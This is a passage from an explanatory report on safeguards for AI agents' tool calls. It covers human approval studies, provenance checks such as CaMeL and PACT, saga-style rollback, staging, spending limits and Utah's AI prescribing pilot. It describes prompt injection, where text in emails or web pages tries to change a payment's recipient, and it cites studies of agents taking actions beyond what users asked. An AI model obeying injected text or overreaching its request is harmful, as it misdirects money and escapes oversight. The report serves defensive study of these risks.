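| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the effect probably helped too, with an adjusted improvement of 7.9 points over the full log, but the interval ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point decline. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They would probably do worse at work, where far fewer than half of the requests are unsafe.

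Reviewing 1,000 refunds at 33 seconds each would take more than nine hours, so a shop has to choose which calls people review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes several products that do this. For example, OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before consequential actions, requires active supervision on sensitive sites and declines some high-risk tasks.

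Fewer prompts don't automatically make people more careful, however. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise 18 simulated actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to allow each action individually. Others first wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of unrequested actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among people who wrote them.

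Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran under "ask" rules, 133 had a person's approval. With a rule like "never refund more than $200", participants would have made the decision in advance.

The question in the prompt also matters. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labeled 125 agent actions as risky or not and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The question "Is this the lamp that broke?" has a right answer, whereas an employee deciding whether a refund is "risky" has no clear standard to apply.

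### Tracking where a value came from

Wrong values can come from attackers as well as from mistakes. An agent reads emails, web pages and attachments that strangers wrote, and any of them may contain text meant to change the recipient or amount of a payment. This is called prompt injection. A provenance check guards against it by recording the source of every value and rejecting values from some sources when the argument is sensitive.

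CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. The other extracts facts from documents but has no access to tools. For a refund, the program might be:

```python
order = get_order("A-7731")               # source: shop database
account = extract(email, "bank account")  # source: customer's email
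issue_refund(order.id, order.lamp_price_cents, account)
```

The first model writes this program without reading the email, so nothing in the email can add a step or change which tool is called. But the email still supplies the account number. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. Before each call, a policy written in code checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. It would refuse this one because an account number for a refund has to come from the payment record.

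The cost is that many legitimate tasks also need information from outside. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, give the example of a user who wants a summary of a web page sent to a manager. The page has to determine the body of the email but must not determine the recipient. Their system, PACT, gives each argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content, and each role has its own minimum level of trust. When the agent combines two values, the result gets the lower trust level of the two:

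trust(combined value) = min(trust₁, trust₂)

The label also has to stay with a value through intermediate steps. Otherwise an agent could copy an account number from a web page into a note, read it back from the note and treat it as its own. In a controlled test, PACT blocked every attack when it tracked labels this way and 80% when it didn't.

Fan and colleagues also compared the two systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attack goals. These are the results for what they consider the three strongest models:

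| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | With CaMeL | With PACT | Attacks that succeeded, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 3.7% |

Both defences stopped every attack, but only one to three of the 27 attacks succeeded without any defence. Stopping those few meant completing 4 to 13 fewer tasks with PACT and 16 to 28 fewer with CaMeL. That looks worthwhile for a bank but not for a lamp shop. A fixed set of attacks also understates the benefit, because a real attacker can keep trying new wording, which doesn't change a correct label.

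The gap between CaMeL and PACT is less certain because PACT's developers measured CaMeL's performance themselves. They describe CaMeL as judging a call as a whole, whereas *CaMeLoT* describes policies that receive a label for each argument. CaMeL might have completed more tasks with more detailed policies.

Newer models resist known attacks better, but some still succeed. In tests that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, no attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even with OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on.

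Provenance checks depend on accurate labels. PACT labels each argument's role and source automatically, and on 20 real tools it got 87.1% of the roles and 77.4% of the sources right. Some values, such as the account number on a supplier's first invoice, have to come from an untrusted document. PACT lets a trusted procedure certify such a value for one purpose, for example after finding the account in a list of verified suppliers. The system can also ask a person to confirm the value, which the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists as an option.

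A provenance check would not stop the $30 refund, because the price and the account both came from the shop's own database, which is the right source for them.

### A booking that fails halfway

Some wrong calls will pass every check, so the shop also needs ways to recover from them. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for relying more on recovery than on prior review. It argued that people can judge an action's result more easily than the code that would produce it. Its system therefore runs the action, shows the result and offers to undo it. When an action can't be undone, the system instead limits what the agent can do.

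Undoing one action is fairly simple, but a task with several steps can stop in the middle. Suppose a customer asks a travel agent's AI for a hotel, a car and a flight. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, use a similar trip to show that each step needs different treatment:

| Step | Can the system undo it? | When it should run |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the hotel, $400 | Yes, for a $40 fee | At once |
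| Reserve the car, $150 | Yes, free of charge | At once |
| Reserve the flight, $300 | Yes, free of charge | At once |
| Email the confirmation | No | After all three reservations succeed |

Suppose an agent sends a request to book a hotel room, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent can't tell whether the booking went through, and if it tries again, the customer may end up with two rooms. An idempotency key, a unique label such as `trip-884-hotel` that the harness sends with the request, prevents this. If the hotel has already processed a request with that key, it returns the first result instead of booking another room. The harness has to use the same key when it retries, because the hotel would treat a request with a new key as a new booking.

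The retry returns booking H-181. The agent then reserves the car, but the flight is sold out. An ordinary agent might stop here and leave the customer with a hotel and a car in a city they can't reach. A saga, a database technique from the 1980s, pairs every step with a compensating action and runs those actions in reverse order after a failure. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapted it to language models. If *T* is a step and *C* its compensating action, the booking runs as

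*T*₁ (hotel), *T*₂ (car), *T*₃ (flight) fails, *C*₂ (cancel the car), *C*₁ (cancel the hotel)

The system then discards the unsent confirmation email. The customer loses the $40 hotel fee. Booking the flight first would have avoided this loss, so it makes sense to start with the step most likely to fail or cheapest to cancel.

A compensating action is itself a tool call, so its arguments can be wrong too. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on a model to find the compensating action and its inputs. A model that swaps two digits and cancels H-118 instead of H-181 cancels someone else's booking and leaves the original mistake in place. It is safer for code to store `cancel_hotel(booking="H-181")` as soon as the hotel returns the booking number.

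Compensation also comes too late for steps like the email. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should never have gone out, because a step failed or timed out, for instance, or the system abandoned the plan:

| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| No recovery | 100% |
| Compensating actions | 80% |
| Restarting from a saved point | 40% |
| Atomix, which holds the email until the end | 0% |
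| Atomix, with the email tool wrongly marked as reversible | 60% |

Two older methods also sent none, but they needed more code for each tool. The last row shows how much depends on a person classifying each tool correctly.

On retail tasks from τ-bench in which 30% of calls were deliberately made to fail, Atomix finished 57% of tasks without leaving anything half done. Restarting from a saved point achieved 53%, and the other methods achieved between 0% and 7%. With only 30 tasks per method, the 4-point difference between the top two is too small to show which is better.

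*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) goes further by staging the whole task. The agent changes a copy of the files, and its outgoing messages wait in a queue. The system then checks everything together and either commits it all or discards it all. In the lamp case, it could detect that the queued message promises $50 while the queued refund is for $30. Cordon stopped all 45 test workflows built so that the harm appeared only across several steps, while rules modelled on existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues designed both the workflows and the versions of the other defences, so the perfect score mainly shows that Cordon handles the problem it was built for.

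Staging has its own problems. While a refund waits in a queue, the agent has no refund number to give the customer. If two actions are both irreversible, the first can succeed and the second fail, and no software on the agent's side can repair that. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's actions may interfere with another's.

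None of these methods helps if every step succeeds with a wrong value. If the agent books the hotel, car and flight for the wrong month, the system commits the whole trip. Cordon or Atomix would catch the error only if someone had added a check on the dates.

### Snapshots, delays and limits

Snapshots, delays and spending limits work even when nobody has noticed an error yet. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of the state, can reverse a wrong change without a compensating action for each tool. But restoring yesterday's database also erases today's correct orders, and it doesn't recover money the shop has already sent. The snapshot must also be stored where the agent's credentials can't delete it, as the lost backups at DataTalks.Club showed.

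Delaying an irreversible action leaves time to cancel it. If the shop holds each refund for an hour and immediately tells the customer "We will refund $30 for the small lamp", the customer can object before any money moves. The delay does little good if nobody receives the details during that hour.

Delaying calls also lowers the expected cost of errors, so the agent needs to ask less often. Suppose a hold lets the shop stop 80% of misdirected sofa refunds. The average loss from a wrong refund falls from $2,000 to $400, so the agent should act without asking when the call is more than 99.75% likely to be right, instead of 99.95%. This raises the acceptable chance of error fivefold, from 0.05% to 0.25%.

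Spending limits cap the loss even if nobody identifies the wrong call. With a limit of $100 per refund and $1,000 per day, an agent that goes wrong at midnight can lose at most $1,000 before an employee arrives in the morning. The daily limit is needed because an agent that can't send $300 at once may send three refunds of $100. Limits would have greatly reduced Lobstar Wilde's loss, but they don't stop small mistakes like the $30 refund, which is below any reasonable limit.

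### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing a combination of these methods in medicine, where a wrong argument can mean the wrong drug. In October, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state had approved an AI system from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne.

The system uses photographs of the face and structured medical data to choose a treatment from a preapproved list. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it serves adults, offers creams and other topical treatments but no pills, and does not cover severe acne. Like the menu of lamps in `refund_item`, the list prevents invented values but not wrong choices. It also limits the harm a wrong choice can do.

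Physicians review those choices in three stages:

| Stage | Physician review |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approval of every prescription before the patient receives it |
| Next stage, covering 500 patients | Daily review after the system has issued the prescriptions |
| Final stage | Weekly review of a sample |

Reviewing prescriptions afterwards is reasonable here because a patient can usually stop using an unsuitable cream. It would be much harder to justify for a drug whose first dose can do lasting harm.

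Utah had already faced objections to an earlier pilot, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Medical Board (2026) complained that the state had not consulted it and argued that every refill needs a clinical decision. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that in the first phase a physician reviews every renewal before it goes out. Nolla worked with the board before launching. But the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, which leaves open whether the system is a medical device that needs federal approval.

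Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, physicians would disagree with up to four of the first 100 prescriptions, though not every disagreement means the system was wrong. Physicians may also approve too readily, as the testers in Anthropic's study did. The pilot could measure how often this happens by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the review queue and cancelling any that physicians approve, so that none reaches a patient.

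The stages become less strict as the number of patients grows, and the published description mentions no error rate that the system has to meet first. One hundred patients is a small sample for that decision, because even if none of them got a wrong prescription, the true error rate could be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level. Five hundred patients without an error would lower that limit to about 0.6%.
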